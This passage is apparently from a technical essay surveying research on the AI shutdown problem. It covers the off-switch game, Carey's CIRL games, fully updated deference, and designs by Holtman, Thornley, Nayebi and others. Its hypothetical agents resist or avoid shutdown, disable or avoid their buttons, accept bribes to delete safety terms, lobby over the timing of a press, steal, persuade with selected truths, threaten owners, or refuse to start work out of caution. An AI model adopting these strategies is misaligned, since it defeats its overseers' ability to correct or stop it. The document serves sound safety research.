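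The last row describes an agent that is certain of its fixed utility function. The human can't tell it anything about the value of its action, so it gains nothing by waiting. If there is a 1 per cent chance that she will stop it by mistake, waiting is worth 9.9 and acting is worth 10, so it acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring is optimal for a robot certain of U only if the human is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a version where the human first communicates her preferences. If she is not fully rational, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

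A robot's uncertainty about its goal gives it no reason to wait if a press of the off switch carries no information about that goal. Suppose the switch goes off at random and the robot gets to act with probability p. Waiting is then worth p times the expected value of U, which is never more than the robot could get by choosing the better of acting and switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared this case to the indifference results of 2015.

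### How much doubt and how reliable a human

A car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this example to introduce humans who make mistakes. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets the robot go ahead when the action is worth U, π′ is the slope of that curve, and C is the event that she overrules what the robot would have done by itself. A steep slope means she reliably permits good actions and stops bad ones. If she pressed the switch at random, the slope would be zero and only the loss would remain. The robot therefore defers if it is unsure and her choices track the value of the action, but not if it is confident and she is erratic.

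Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated a robot's value to a customer whose preferences it can observe only roughly. The value was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched its evidence. Extra doubt strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes the need to balance this incentive against usefulness.

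### When every hypothesis favours carrying on

Soares and colleagues had already considered uncertainty about the goal in 2015. They imagined an agent that maximizes the internal satisfaction of all humans, whose programmers expect to stop it by telling it that they are dissatisfied. The agent doesn't know whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, so it has a reason to find out. But it would still resist anyone who tried to prevent the drugging by turning it off.

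This follows from the formula for the off-switch game. Suppose one drug is worth 10 and the other 6, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Either choice has a positive value, so L is 0 and the agent gains nothing by deferring. Uncertainty gives the agent a reason to defer only if it thinks stopping might be better than anything it would otherwise do.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed small games in which a programming error removes that possibility. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a human and a robot share a goal that only the human knows. In Carey's basic game, a safe action is worth 1 to the human, and a risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on her preferences. She knows which and recommends an action, and then the AI chooses. In one game out of ten,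 a sign error in the AI's reward function makes it score the −50 outcome as +54.

The faulty AI expects either 2 or 54 from the risky action. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever she recommends. As a result, she loses 50 points in 5 per cent of all games, an average of 2.5 per game, and she can't win that much back in the others. Carey then added a shutdown option worth 0 to her and tested whether any strategy would let her come out ahead.

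| Shutdown arrangement | What the faulty AI does when it matters | Can she come out ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI decides whether to obey | Ignores the instruction | No |
| Code forces the AI to obey | Shuts down | Yes, by 0.9 on average |
| Code forces it to obey, but it can avoid the state where the button works | Avoids that state | No |
| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as does an AI without the error | No, she gets 0 |
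| As above, with an indifference payment, and avoiding the button costs a little | Shuts down | Yes |
| As above, with an indifference payment, and avoiding the button earns a little | Avoids the button | No |

The last two rows test what Carey called "a very naive interpretation" of utility indifference. Once the AI reaches the state where the button works, its reward for shutting down equals the reward it would expect from continuing. It is therefore indifferent to being shut down in that state, but it will avoid the state for any small benefit, such as another use for the button's hardware. Soares and colleagues found the same neglect of the button in their construction site example.

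Carey also considered giving the AI as much reward as it could expect from avoiding shutdown altogether. The AI would then be indifferent, which leaves its choice undefined. If the designers told it to settle ties in the human's favour, it would defer to her in every decision that could affect the chance of shutdown, and there would be little point in giving it any autonomy.

All of this is consistent with the off-switch theorem, which assumes that the robot's beliefs about the human are correct. But a button that works only if the prior and the reward function contain no serious errors will fail in many of the cases people want it for, even if any method fails when the programmers get it wrong and a sign error in one system out of ten is a high rate.

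A faulty model is also hard to detect from outside. Smitha Milli and colleagues had proposed that an AI should follow orders for a while and check whether its model predicts them, deferring permanently if it doesn't. Carey's counterexample is an AI that represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts its orders perfectly, passes the check, and from then on always performs the bad action, so if the good action is shutting down, it never shuts down. Carey wanted a small shutdown module that programmers could verify separately, and that the AI would have a slight incentive to keep even if much of the rest of the system were wrong. He thought it was feasible to describe such a system within CIRL.

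### The agent that has learned all it can

Even a robot with sensible doubts about its goal might prefer to resolve them without handing over control. In the example where deferring is worth 6, the robot could disable its switch, find out the value of the action another way, then decide for itself. If investigating loses it nothing, this is also worth 6. If the human decides wrongly one time in ten, deferring is worth 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 8, or 4.6, so the robot does better by disabling the switch. In the game, the robot can learn about its goal only from the human's decision about the switch, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged as an important limitation.

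MIRI calls the general difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. While the AI is unsure of the colour, it has a reason to pay attention to people. Once they tell it the colour is red, it has nothing more to learn from them and no reason to let them stop it. If it can predict this, it has a reason to avoid shutdown even while it is unsure, because staying on lets it ask about the colour and then make the paperclips.

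The post includes replies by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, and Yudkowsky's answers. Russell objected that the paperclip AI must have started with a prior that gave zero probability to everything people really want. With a reasonable prior, he argued, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep learning. He added that continuing to observe is also an action people might object to, for example if the AI is blocking a railway line, so the AI would have a reason to ask about that too. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, he saw no problem with it.

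Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops consulting people once it no longer expects to learn enough to make asking worthwhile, even if it is still uncertain. He believes that any learning rule people now know how to write down would leave the AI with a goal far from human values at that point.

Russell was less worried about small errors. He argued that if the AI's goal differs from the true one by 0.1 per cent, people still get at least 99.9 per cent of the value they could have had. Whether this is right depends on how we measure the difference. If the two utility functions never differ by more than 0.1 per cent of their range on any outcome, maximizing the wrong one can lose at most 0.2 per cent of the range. But a function that leaves out one of a thousand things people care about can look almost right and still give its highest score to an outcome that people would find terrible.

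Astral Codex Ten concluded that Russell and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. Russell makes a good case that a rule for learning human preferences is easier to get right than a complete list of them, and Yudkowsky agreed that such a rule would be progress towards an AI that people never need to stop. But Russell's argument that the AI would let people stop it works only if the prior is good enough.

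### Misleading answers

In the hotel example from Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, the robot's prior may be perfectly reasonable. An assistant called Rob is thinking of booking an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking is worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40. If Alice always answers correctly, asking is worth 0.9 × 45, or 40.5. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, deferring to it is worth

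0.9 × 45 × (1 − ε) − 0.1 × 5 × ε = 40.5 − 41ε.

If ε is above about 1.2 per cent, Rob does better by booking without asking. Rob might mishear Alice, or she might lie or be wrong about what she wants. For any error rate above zero, there is a similar example with a more confident robot.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likened deferring to getting free information, which never makes an ordinary expected utility maximizer worse off on average. Neth shows that the comparison fails because deferring also means obeying the answer. If the error rate is 2 per cent, obeying Alice's answer is worth 39.68 to Rob. Hearing it and then choosing freely is worth 40, the same as not hearing it, because he would book the hotel whatever she said. More communication may not help either. Garber et al. (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, studied cases where the human and the AI have different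 information, and found that letting them exchange a limited amount of it can make the AI defer less.

One could defend Rob for ignoring an answer that is probably mistaken, just as the car should ignore the toddler. Neth accepts that this is rational from Rob's point of view, but argues that Rob's judgement is only as good as its prior. Designers turned to uncertainty because they couldn't write down the right utility function, and the right prior over utility functions is presumably just as hard to write down. In his example, Rob has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If Rob is confident enough in the plan and slightly distrusts our answers, it goes ahead without asking.

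Neth also questions whether AI agents will always value information. The theorem about free information assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update its probabilities by conditionalization, the standard rule. Agents that give extra weight to worst cases, or that lack precise probabilities, sometimes do better by their own standards by refusing to learn something. In the setting of the 2015 paper, designers can exclude such agents because they choose the decision rule, but they can't so easily make the agent certain of how it will update. Exact conditionalization is computationally intractable, and an agent that knows it is a physical machine should allow for some chance of a fault. If there is any such chance, however small, a maximizer should turn down free information in some situations.

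Neth concludes that strong assumptions make it possible to prove that an agent will defer but may not hold for real agents, while weaker assumptions cover more agents but allow little to be proved. He leaves open whether assumptions in between could cover more agents and still support the proof.

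## Later designs that give up an assumption

The goal of the 2015 paper was an agent that is indifferent to whether its shutdown button is pressed. The paper assumed that nothing in the world could alter the agent's utility function, that the agent's preferences covered every pair of outcomes, and that its utilities were real numbers. Each later design gives up one of these assumptions or drops part of the goal.

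### A utility function that the agent can lose

In the three-step model, no action can change U. Holtman blames part of the paper's negative result on this, because an agent that can't lose its shutdown behaviour has no reason to protect it. In his own model, the agent's reward function is part of the world, like the factory and the people, and the agent or anything else might rewrite it. The agent predicts what it would do with a rewritten function, but scores the result by its current one. Those actions would usually score worse, so the agent has a reason to keep its current function.

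The agent follows a normal reward function until somebody presses the button and a shutdown function afterwards. At the moment of the press it receives a balancing payment:

payment = V_N − V_S.

When the shutdown button is pressed, the agent receives a payment in utility of V_N − V_S. V_N is the utility an agent with only the normal function could expect from then on, and V_S is the same for an agent with only the shutdown function. The agent's expected total after a press is therefore V_S + (V_N − V_S), or V_N. Up to the press, it makes the same calculation as an agent with only the normal function and so chooses the same actions. After the press, the payment is fixed, so the agent follows the shutdown function.

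The new term resembles the correction term f, but it starts from the situation when the button is pressed instead of averaging over cases without a press. Holtman compared the two in his simulated car factory. He offered the agent a gamble that would produce 20 cars or none, together with a free mechanical arm that would press the button if the gamble failed. With the 2015 formula, the agent gambled at every chance of winning he tried, from 30 to 70 per cent, but with the new term it refused when the chance was below 50 per cent. The new term also stopped the agent from lobbying over when the public would press the button, at all five levels of lobbying power shown.

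The agent now has a reason to protect its shutdown goal. Suppose its work is worth 10 and a proper shutdown is worth 1. If something corrupts the shutdown goal so that the agent would achieve only 0.4 by the original standard, the compensating term still subtracts the 1 that an intact agent would have achieved. The total after a press falls from 10 to 0.4 + 10 − 1, or 9.4. As long as a press is possible, the agent would give something up to prevent the corruption.

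The agent has no such reason to protect its equipment. If the brakes wear out, an intact shutdown agent would do worse too, so the compensation covers the loss. In the simulation, the agent would not give up one car to preserve its ability to make electric cars, which it needed after the press. Holtman therefore deducts 10,000 points in any state where a shutdown agent could expect less than 5. The deduction applies both before the press and in the imagined future that sets V_N, so it gives the agent no reason to change the timing of the press. With this rule, the agent gave up the car. The rule requires only an adequate shutdown, so it doesn't lead to endless inspections.

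### Does the layer meet the five requirements?

Holtman states that his agent meets all five requirements, plus a sixth, that it maintain whatever a shutdown needs. His proofs cover the first and the fifth. For the second and third, he relies on engineers to ensure that interfering with the button reduces the agent's output. When interfering reduced a step's output by 1 per cent, the simulated agent left the button alone. When interfering raised output by 1 per cent, the agent pressed the button or disabled it. He suggests having a remote centre keep sending signed permission to continue. If the messages stopped, that would count as a press, and the agent would have to break the encryption to forge a message.

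The fourth requirement is the least secure. The deduction stops the agent from building a second car line that nobody can halt, but it doesn't stop the agent from building such a line for petrol engines alone, because the shutdown function counts only finished cars. Holtman expects capable agents to prefer stoppable subagents anyway, since they may want to redirect them. That seems plausible, but an agent that can stop the engine line still has no reason to do so after someone presses the shutdown button.

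Yudkowsky said, before reading the paper, that he would be very surprised if it did what its abstract claims. Alex Turner, who helped prove the theorem on power-seeking, had read part of it. He objected that it proves a formal property of agents and assumes somebody has already identified "the button is pressed" in the agent's model of the world. He asked how such an agent would tell a person pressing the button from a rock falling on it. He also thought this kind of indifference was necessary for corrigibility but not enough. Holtman replied that the agent doesn't have to recognize the rock, because any press should stop it and an occasional accidental stop is acceptable. He conceded that the paper uses "corrigible" both informally and formally, but said the layer is meant to produce only the formal properties the paper lists.

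Holtman's answer about the rock is good, but he reports in the revised paper that he later found an agent that satisfies all six requirements and still does some "lobbying for other reasons". This supports Turner's other point.

### Bribes, sabotage and wasted investments

The proofs also assume that the agent is able to keep its reward function. In one simulation, a visitor offered the agent extra petrol cars if it deleted the balancing term from that function. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, and afterwards it lobbied to delay the press of its stop button. Deducting 10,000 points for any change to its reward function raised the number of cars it required to 5,006. Holtman warns against setting this deduction too high, because the agent would then devote a lot of resources to protection from giant meteorites and would give in to anyone who threatened to alter its function, even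 if the threat was barely credible.

Holtman found a stranger failure while trying to complete a proof. The agent could build a device that reads its reward function and wrecks electric car production if it finds only the shutdown function installed. The agent always has the combined function, so the device goes off only in the imagined future used to calculate V_S. If V_S drops from 1 to 0, the total after a press becomes 1 + 10 − 0, or 11, so the agent builds the device and lobbies for an early press. Holtman fixed this by calculating V_S for an agent that keeps the combined function installed but acts on the shutdown part, so the device doesn't go off in that calculation either.

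The remaining drawback is that the agent invests as if nobody will ever correct it. In the simulation, it stopped production at step 6 to build a faster petrol line, although it could predict that the public would ban petrol cars before the line made any. It also declined to build a line that would have doubled its output of electric cars after the button press.

For the same reason, it would take bad bets on its own future conduct. It would sign a contract that provides one car now but takes a hundred from its owner if petrol production ever stops. It judges bets on the button press more sensibly because V_N includes their results, but such a bet gives it an incentive to influence whether the button is pressed. Holtman notes that the compensating term does not cancel any such incentive already in the normal utility function. Audere's proof that no agent can always combine indifference with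 sane betting applies here too.

### Comparing only lives of equal length

Thornley gives up Completeness, the premise of his Second Theorem that rules out gaps in an agent's preferences. His agents have preferences only between courses of events in which shutdown comes at the same time. His earlier fact-finding agent would still prefer a long life with four facts to a long life with three, but it would have no preference between any long life and any short one.

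Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent without a preference chooses at random. He argues that such an agent would still not choose at random whether to resist shutdown, because a competent agent never treats any length of life as impossible. Resisting makes an early shutdown less likely and allowing it makes one more likely, but every length remains possible either way. The agent can therefore compare the two options one length at a time.

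In his example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can give up one paperclip to resist shutdown.

| Option | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Chance of a late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximizer resists the shutdown because 1.8 is more than 1.2, but Thornley's agent allows it because allowing it is better by one paperclip whichever length the agent gets. He derives this from a further premise, that an agent with no preference between some outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. For example, someone who doesn't mind which flavour an ice-cream wheel lands on has no reason to bribe the seller to bias the spin.

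Comparing lengths one at a time doesn't settle a choice where one option is better for short lives and the other for long lives, as with most investments. Thornley adds conditions that put lives of different lengths on a common scale, and proves that the agent then ranks actions by, in effect,

Σₙ wₙ · E[u | shutdown at time n; a].

The weights wₙ don't depend on the action, so the agent behaves like a person convinced that nothing they do can change their chance of dying at any given moment. That person would still make long-term investments but would see no point in trying to live longer. Designers who write the decision rule themselves could use this formula directly.

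The formula has the same form as Arbital's fixed weights on U_N and U_S, and like them it rewards the agent for managing the news. In Thornley's example, the agent has earned $2, and a coin toss decides whether it could earn $3 more. If the extra $3 is available, people will probably switch the agent off before it earns the money. The agent can build a robot in advance that resists shutdown only in that case, raising its chance of staying on from 20 to 80 per cent. Average earnings in the cases with a late shutdown then rise from $2.50 to $3.33, while those in the early cases stay at $2. With equal weights, the agent builds the robot if it costs less than about 42 cents.

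Thornley expects this to cause little trouble. Such advance commitments use up resources, and an agent that hasn't made one has no reason to resist once the coin has landed. He also expects the agent to choose the method that takes the least effort, which people will often notice easily because hiding it would take more.

An agent that won't give up anything to delay a shutdown also won't do so to keep the shutdown button working. It might build a factory on top of its only button because the site is convenient, so Thornley recommends several independent ways to switch it off. He is less worried about successors, because copying itself is the easiest way for the agent to get help and the copies would have the same preferences. This reasoning doesn't cover machines that aren't copies, such as cranes and excavators. The agent has a reason to give those a stop function only if its preferences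 extend to what happens after its own shutdown.

The agent might also try to fill the gaps in its preferences to avoid being exploited. A trader can sometimes lead an agent with such gaps through a series of exchanges until it pays for something it could have had for free. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it, without filling the gaps.

### What neutrality about shutdown costs

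For agents that learn, Thornley proposes reducing the reward when an agent repeatedly chooses the same length of life. The agent can't observe or remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between lengths, and its best option is to choose at random. He and several co-authors tested this method on simple reinforcement learners and found that it worked.

Thorstad has objected that performance would suffer, and one of Thornley's own examples shows how much it could. An agent managing somebody's money can earn $1 honestly, with a 1 per cent chance of being shut down early, or steal $2, with a 99 per cent chance of being shut down early. If it stays on, it will earn another $100 either way. Stealing brings in $1 more whether or not the agent is shut down early, so the agent steals, and the owner's expected gain falls from $100 to $3.

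Thornley replies that people can switch the agent off and retrain it until theft counts against it. This is a fair reply for theft, which people would recognize as a fault. But the agent will undervalue staying in operation in every task, including those where it does nothing wrong. This problem is at least limited to shutdown itself. A rubbish-collecting robot will still wait for a gap in the traffic, because a collision isn't a shutdown signal and a wrecked robot can't collect rubbish.

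Fixed weights also lead to bad bets. Suppose the designers give a late shutdown a weight of 0.99 and an early one 0.01, and the true chance of a late shutdown then drops to 50 per cent. The agent would accept a bet that wins $1 after a late shutdown and loses $50 after an early one, because it values the bet at $0.99 − $0.50, or 49 cents, even though the bet loses $24.50 on average.

### Ranking obedience above the task

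Holtman and Thornley try to leave the agent with no stake in the button. Nayebi gives it a large stake in obeying, and gives up the idea that U_N alone should guide it until somebody presses the button. His agent adds up five weighted scores:

1. Deference is +1 for proposing an action and waiting for a person's answer, and −1 for acting at once or switching itself off.
2. Switch access loses points for any change in the probability that the off switch works.
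3. Truthfulness is +1 if everything the agent tells the person is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Caution loses points for changes in a list of other measures, such as whether the power supply still works.
5. The task score lies between −B and B.

The weights have to be far enough apart that the agent can't make up for disobedience with gains elsewhere. Suppose B is 10 and the weights are 120, 80, 70, 60 and 1. Acting without waiting lowers the agent's score by 2 × 120, or 240 points. The agent could gain at most 140 from truthfulness, 60 from caution and 20 from the task, and nothing from the switch, which waiting doesn't affect. That makes 220, so it waits. Theorem 1 states that, with suitable weights, the best policy in a single round always waits, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and avoids the caution penalty. It also does the task as well as any other policy that meets these conditions.

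This specifies how to trade off safety against work, which the 2015 requirements did not, but the agent has to ask permission for everything it does. The designers also have to define the scores correctly. For instance, a truthful agent can still mention only the facts that would persuade a person to agree, and it has a reason to do so if the task score favours going ahead.

In a version published in February 2026, Nayebi adds a measure of whether anyone could reach the shutdown state in the next step. The agent can still talk an operator out of pressing the switch without affecting this measure, because the operator could still reach that state. Another new measure records whether the agent's five scores and their weights are unchanged.

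The revised version also changes the baseline for the caution score. The 2025 version compared the world after an action with the world before it, so the agent would have lost points whenever people corrected its values. The revised version compares the world after an action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing during that step, so the agent now loses points for preventing a correction that people were about to make.

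### How far Nayebi's guarantees reach

Nayebi also allows for imperfect scores and planning. Suppose the agent's estimate of its total score is never off by more than ε₁, and its plan falls short of the best by at most ε₂. The chance that it acts without approval, lies or incurs a caution penalty in one round is then at most C × (ε₂ + 4ε₁). With the weights above, and with every incautious action losing at least half a point on the fourth score, C is 1/20 + 1/60 + 1/10, or 1/6. To keep this bound below 1 per cent, ε₂ + 4ε₁ must stay below 0.06, on a total score that can vary by hundreds of points. The abstract describes the error as mean-squared, which is an average, but the theorem assumes a limit on the worst error over every possible history.

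The theorem for many rounds doesn't cover agents that look far ahead, which are the main concern in the shutdown problem. It requires each safety margin to exceed 2M × γ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and M is the sum of the five weights, with the last multiplied by B. One of the margins can't be larger than the fourth weight, and M is more than four times that weight, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. An agent like this values a reward at the next step at less than a ninth of the same reward now, so it hardly plans ahead. Even when the condition holds, the bound loosens quickly, and with γ at 0.05 it is about 168,000 times looser after five rounds than after one.

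Nayebi meets the fourth requirement by stipulating that every agent created through a special "spawn" action inherits the five scores. He also considers attackers who rewrite the agent. No program can decide for every altered agent whether it will ever misbehave, because such a program could also solve the halting problem, which asks whether an arbitrary program ever stops. But it is feasible to check an agent over a limited number of steps.

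### Infinite priority

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, by Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon, gives obedience infinite priority over the task. The robot receives a command to shut down or carry on, and chooses both whether to comply and how to do its task. The paper assumes that the robot's preferences about shutdown and about the task don't depend on each other, so its utility is a shutdown term plus a task term. Under this assumption, the robot can obey both commands in every case only if the shutdown term depends on which command it received (Proposition 6).

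A large enough bonus for obeying would make the robot accept shutdown. If the task is worth between 0 and 10, a bonus of 11 is enough. With k such tasks, the robot could gain up to 10k by disobeying, so the bonus has to grow with k, which may have no limit. An infinite bonus would make the robot useless, because infinity plus 10 equals infinity plus 2 and the robot could no longer tell good work from bad.

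Proposition 7 shows that the robot can instead use an ordered pair of scores. The robot compares options by obedience first, and by task performance only if they are equally obedient. This gives up the Archimedean property, by which enough small gains outweigh any large one.

The propositions concern a robot that has already received its command, so in the three-step model they determine the second action but not the first. Suppose a broom can pour only while it is running. Obeying an order to carry on scores (1, 10), and obeying an order to shut down scores (1, 0). Both score 1 for obedience, so the task score breaks the tie, and the broom has a reason to prevent the order to shut down. Designers would still have to add something that protects the people giving the command.

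Infinite priority also brings back the problem of safety "at all costs". If the robot can always make its obedience slightly more certain, it will never start work. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge this problem with rules such as "do not kill", which might forbid a robot to drive because of the small risk of an accident. They consider shutdown easier, because the command is clear and people can prepare for its effects, much as a pilot can take over when an autopilot switches off. They leave open how to implement the ranked utilities.

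The uncertainty and incomplete preferences in Benavoli and colleagues' title concern a different part of the paper, about a robot that learns what a person wants. People who must always choose between two options, even ones they can't compare, may choose differently on different days. To the robot this looks like error, which weakens its reason to defer to them. Benavoli and colleagues prove that letting people answer "I can't compare these" removes this source of apparent error. A robot that learns only one best estimate of a person's preferences can still lose its reason to defer if the person makes real mistakes.

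### Agents that want to be switched off

Goldstein and Robinson drop the ban on seeking shutdown and make shutdown the agent's only final goal. People can get useful work from such an agent by switching it off when the work is done. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Vincent Conitzer considers when it would be a good idea to make shutdown an AI's primary goal. With that goal, an agent able to overpower its operators would use that ability to switch itself off.

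The 2015 paper's theorem on provocation predicts that this agent will sometimes threaten people to get switched off. But switching it off both meets its demand and disarms it, while giving in to a paperclip maximizer would only strengthen it. Goldstein and Robinson also see such behaviour as a tripwire that alerts people to dangerous abilities.

Switching off an agent when it makes a threat works if the threat itself does little damage and people act in time, but it doesn't make the agent useful. Suppose a broom's goal is to be switched off. Filling the cauldron gives it a 95 per cent chance of that, and threatening its owner gives it a 99 per cent chance, so it threatens its owner instead of filling the cauldron. If the owner ignores one threat in ten, filling the cauldron becomes the better option, but the broom may carry out a threat that the owner ignores.

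Designers also have to decide what counts as being shut down. If the goal is to stay off forever, the agent has a reason to harm anyone who might restart it. If a brief shutdown is enough, that reason disappears, but the agent also has no reason to stop the machines it leaves running.

| Design | What it gives up | Manipulation | Protecting the mechanism | Bad bets | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
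| Balancing layer | A utility function that nothing can alter | No motive if interference is costly, but a bet on the press creates one | Protects its shutdown goal and, with a penalty, its equipment | Accepts bad bets on its own conduct after a press | Invests as if nobody will correct it |
| Incomplete preferences | Completeness | Won't pay to resist, but may arrange resistance before good news | Won't pay to keep the button working | Bets on shutdown at fixed odds | Risks shutdown for small gains |
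| Five weighted scores | Pursuing only U_N before a press | May persuade people with selected truths | Keeps the switch working, and spawned agents inherit the scores | Must get approval first | Asks before every action |
| Infinite priority | The Archimedean property | May influence which command people give | Protects its obedience at any price | Gives up any amount of work for slightly surer obedience | May never start work |
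| Shutdown as the goal | The ban on causing a press, and U_N as the final goal | Seeks a press, possibly through threats | Keeps its own switch working, but may leave other machines running | Would stake anything else on being switched off | Works only while people control the switch |

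## Does being able to read the utility function help?

A common lesson drawn from the failed constructions is that being able to read an agent's goals doesn't make the agent willing to be switched off. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. In these studies, the designers write the whole utility function and can read every line of it.
2. No construction they examined met all five requirements.
3. So an agent's resistance to shutdown comes from what it maximizes, not from its goal being hidden.
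4. So transparency alone does not solve the shutdown problem.

One example is enough to show that an agent with a readable goal can still resist shutdown. Anyone can read the three lines of the broom's program, yet the broom still jams its switch. But people often draw a stronger conclusion, that designers who can read and write the goal still can't build a useful agent that accepts shutdown. That conclusion depends on the failed constructions, and the steps leading to it need qualifying.

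### Knowing the formula and knowing what follows from it

Designers who can read the utility function may still be unable to calculate its value. The correction term f takes one line to write, but calculating it requires the agent's probabilities and its best plan under each utility function. Soares and colleagues admitted that designers may not have the necessary expected values when they build the agent.

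The number of possible plans grows quickly with their length. If the broom can choose among 30 movements at each of ten steps, it has 30¹⁰ possible plans, or about 590 trillion. The rule "score 1 if the cauldron ends up full" ranks all of them, but you can't tell from reading it whether the best plan uses a bucket, a fire hose or a diverted stream.

Armstrong designed his 2010 method for cases where people can read the utility function but can't understand it. He hoped to keep the added compensation simple and in one place, so that people could easily verify it and an AI rewriting its goals would find it hard to remove unnoticed. His method therefore requires only a small part of the agent to be transparent.

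In the toy example with the coin and the mechanical arm, anyone can calculate what the agent will do, and it builds the arm anyway, because the designers' foresight doesn't affect its decision. Foresight helps only because the designers can decide not to run the agent. Toy examples like this partly answer the objection that the failures of designers who can read the goal but not the plans show little about full transparency.

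Making an agent accept shutdown would be much easier if designers had complete foresight, because they could reward the right action in every situation. The failed constructions are therefore evidence about designers who can read a goal but can't foresee everything it leads to. They are much weaker evidence about designers who could also inspect each plan before the agent carried it out.

### Writing down what "shut down" means

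The constructions also assume that somebody has written the shutdown function, U_S. Writing it is easy if the agent runs on a single computer and has hardly affected the outside world, since the agent can save its state to disk and turn off the power. Soares and colleagues contrasted this with a half-finished building, where stopping immediately may be dangerous and stopping in an orderly way may be slow.

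Suppose the designers compromise by having U_S deduct 1 point for each hour the agent stays active after people press the shutdown button and 1,000 points for each injury. A crane is holding a steel beam. Dropping it immediately has a 5 per cent chance of injuring someone, an expected loss of 50 points, while lowering it takes an hour and loses 1 point, so the agent lowers it, as the designers would want. But if the agent also estimates that a half-built wall has a 20 per cent chance of eventually falling on someone, preventing this is worth 200 points. The agent would then keep working on the wall for up to 200 hours, more than eight days after people told it to stop. The agent's own estimate of the danger determines how long it stays active.

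The designers might also deduct a point for every drum of solvent left on the site. The agent could then avoid the deduction by dumping the drums over the fence. Soares and colleagues expected this kind of problem from any shutdown policy that requires an agent to dispose of dangerous materials. They used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for satisfying a goal as written in a way that defeats its purpose, "perverse instantiation".

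Designers can read every number in this U_S and see what the agent gains and loses points for, but they will notice the mistake only if they think of the fence.

### How much a failed search proves

No construction examined in these studies met all five requirements, but that doesn't prove that none could. The 2015 theorems refute particular formulas, and the later impossibility results hold only under certain conditions. The remaining evidence is that people searched for a solution and didn't find one.

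MIRI's unsuccessful workshops with mathematicians were part of this search. In the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) add that the lack of a good idea doesn't mean every approach has been tried. They say the world has put far less effort into the problem than into string theory, and nobody has offered researchers the seven-figure salaries to work on it that they can get for making AI more capable.

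They still think the experience is informative. They argue that if there were a natural design for an AI that lets people fix their mistakes, one might hope to find a simple mathematical version of it in toy models, and that real-world complications won't make the problem easier. On a companion page, *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, they write that the obstacles in toy models probably reflect messier ones in reality. According to *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, an earlier draft of these resources said the intuitions gained from this work were the real reason they were strongly confident that the problem is hard.

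A failed search for a simple solution is stronger evidence that none exists if the search was likely to succeed. Suppose you initially think there is a 50 per cent chance that a simple solution exists. If the workshops had a 30 per cent chance of finding it if it exists, their failure lowers your estimate to 0.35 / 0.85, or about 41 per cent. If they had a 90 per cent chance, it falls to 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares's comments about the lack of effort suggest that the workshops' chance was closer to 30 per cent than to 90.

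Several commenters on the forum post thought the workshops justified less confidence than MIRI has. One pointed out that the 2015 paper considers only expected utility maximizers and thought the arguments for this restriction were weak. Another would have expected about twenty papers, each relaxing some assumptions, proving impossibility theorems and listing ways around them. The same commenter compared the 2015 result to the VC dimension, a measure of complexity from learning theory. People might have concluded from it that neural networks would never work because they would fit their training data too closely.

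One participant defended MIRI by arguing that expected utility theory is the best theory of rational agents we have, and that rejecting its conclusions because of its flaws would be like rejecting the predictions of Newton's theory of gravity. Researcher Jan Kulveit replied that the theory describes people, companies and language models badly, partly because it doesn't account for the resources that computation takes.

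Kulveit's objection is a good reason not to extend the 2015 results to every intelligent system, but it matters less for agents deliberately built as maximizers. Even a commenter who favoured other designs thought the record suggested that no clever trick would make such agents corrigible.

### Is the fault in the goal or in maximizing it?

The agents in these constructions resist shutdown even though their utility functions can be read, so an agent can resist without having a hidden goal. But a hidden goal could still be the main cause of resistance in another agent.

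The fault may lie in the decision to maximize rather than in what the agent maximizes. Designers who write the utility function also choose the decision rule, and they don't have to choose maximization. Thornley's later agents, whose preferences have gaps, treat the button differently from an ordinary maximizer, even though their preferences are just as easy to read. If a design like this works, the failures of 2015 were due to the choice of maximization.

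A commenter on the Arbital page about utility indifference argued that indifference treats some symptoms of a lack of intellectual humility but not the cause. As the commenter understood it, people study corrigibility because it should follow from some kind of intellectual humility, which nobody yet knows how to model. The commenter thought it would be more natural to make the AI properly uncertain about what is right, or to have it adopt its users' own preferences about when to shut it down.

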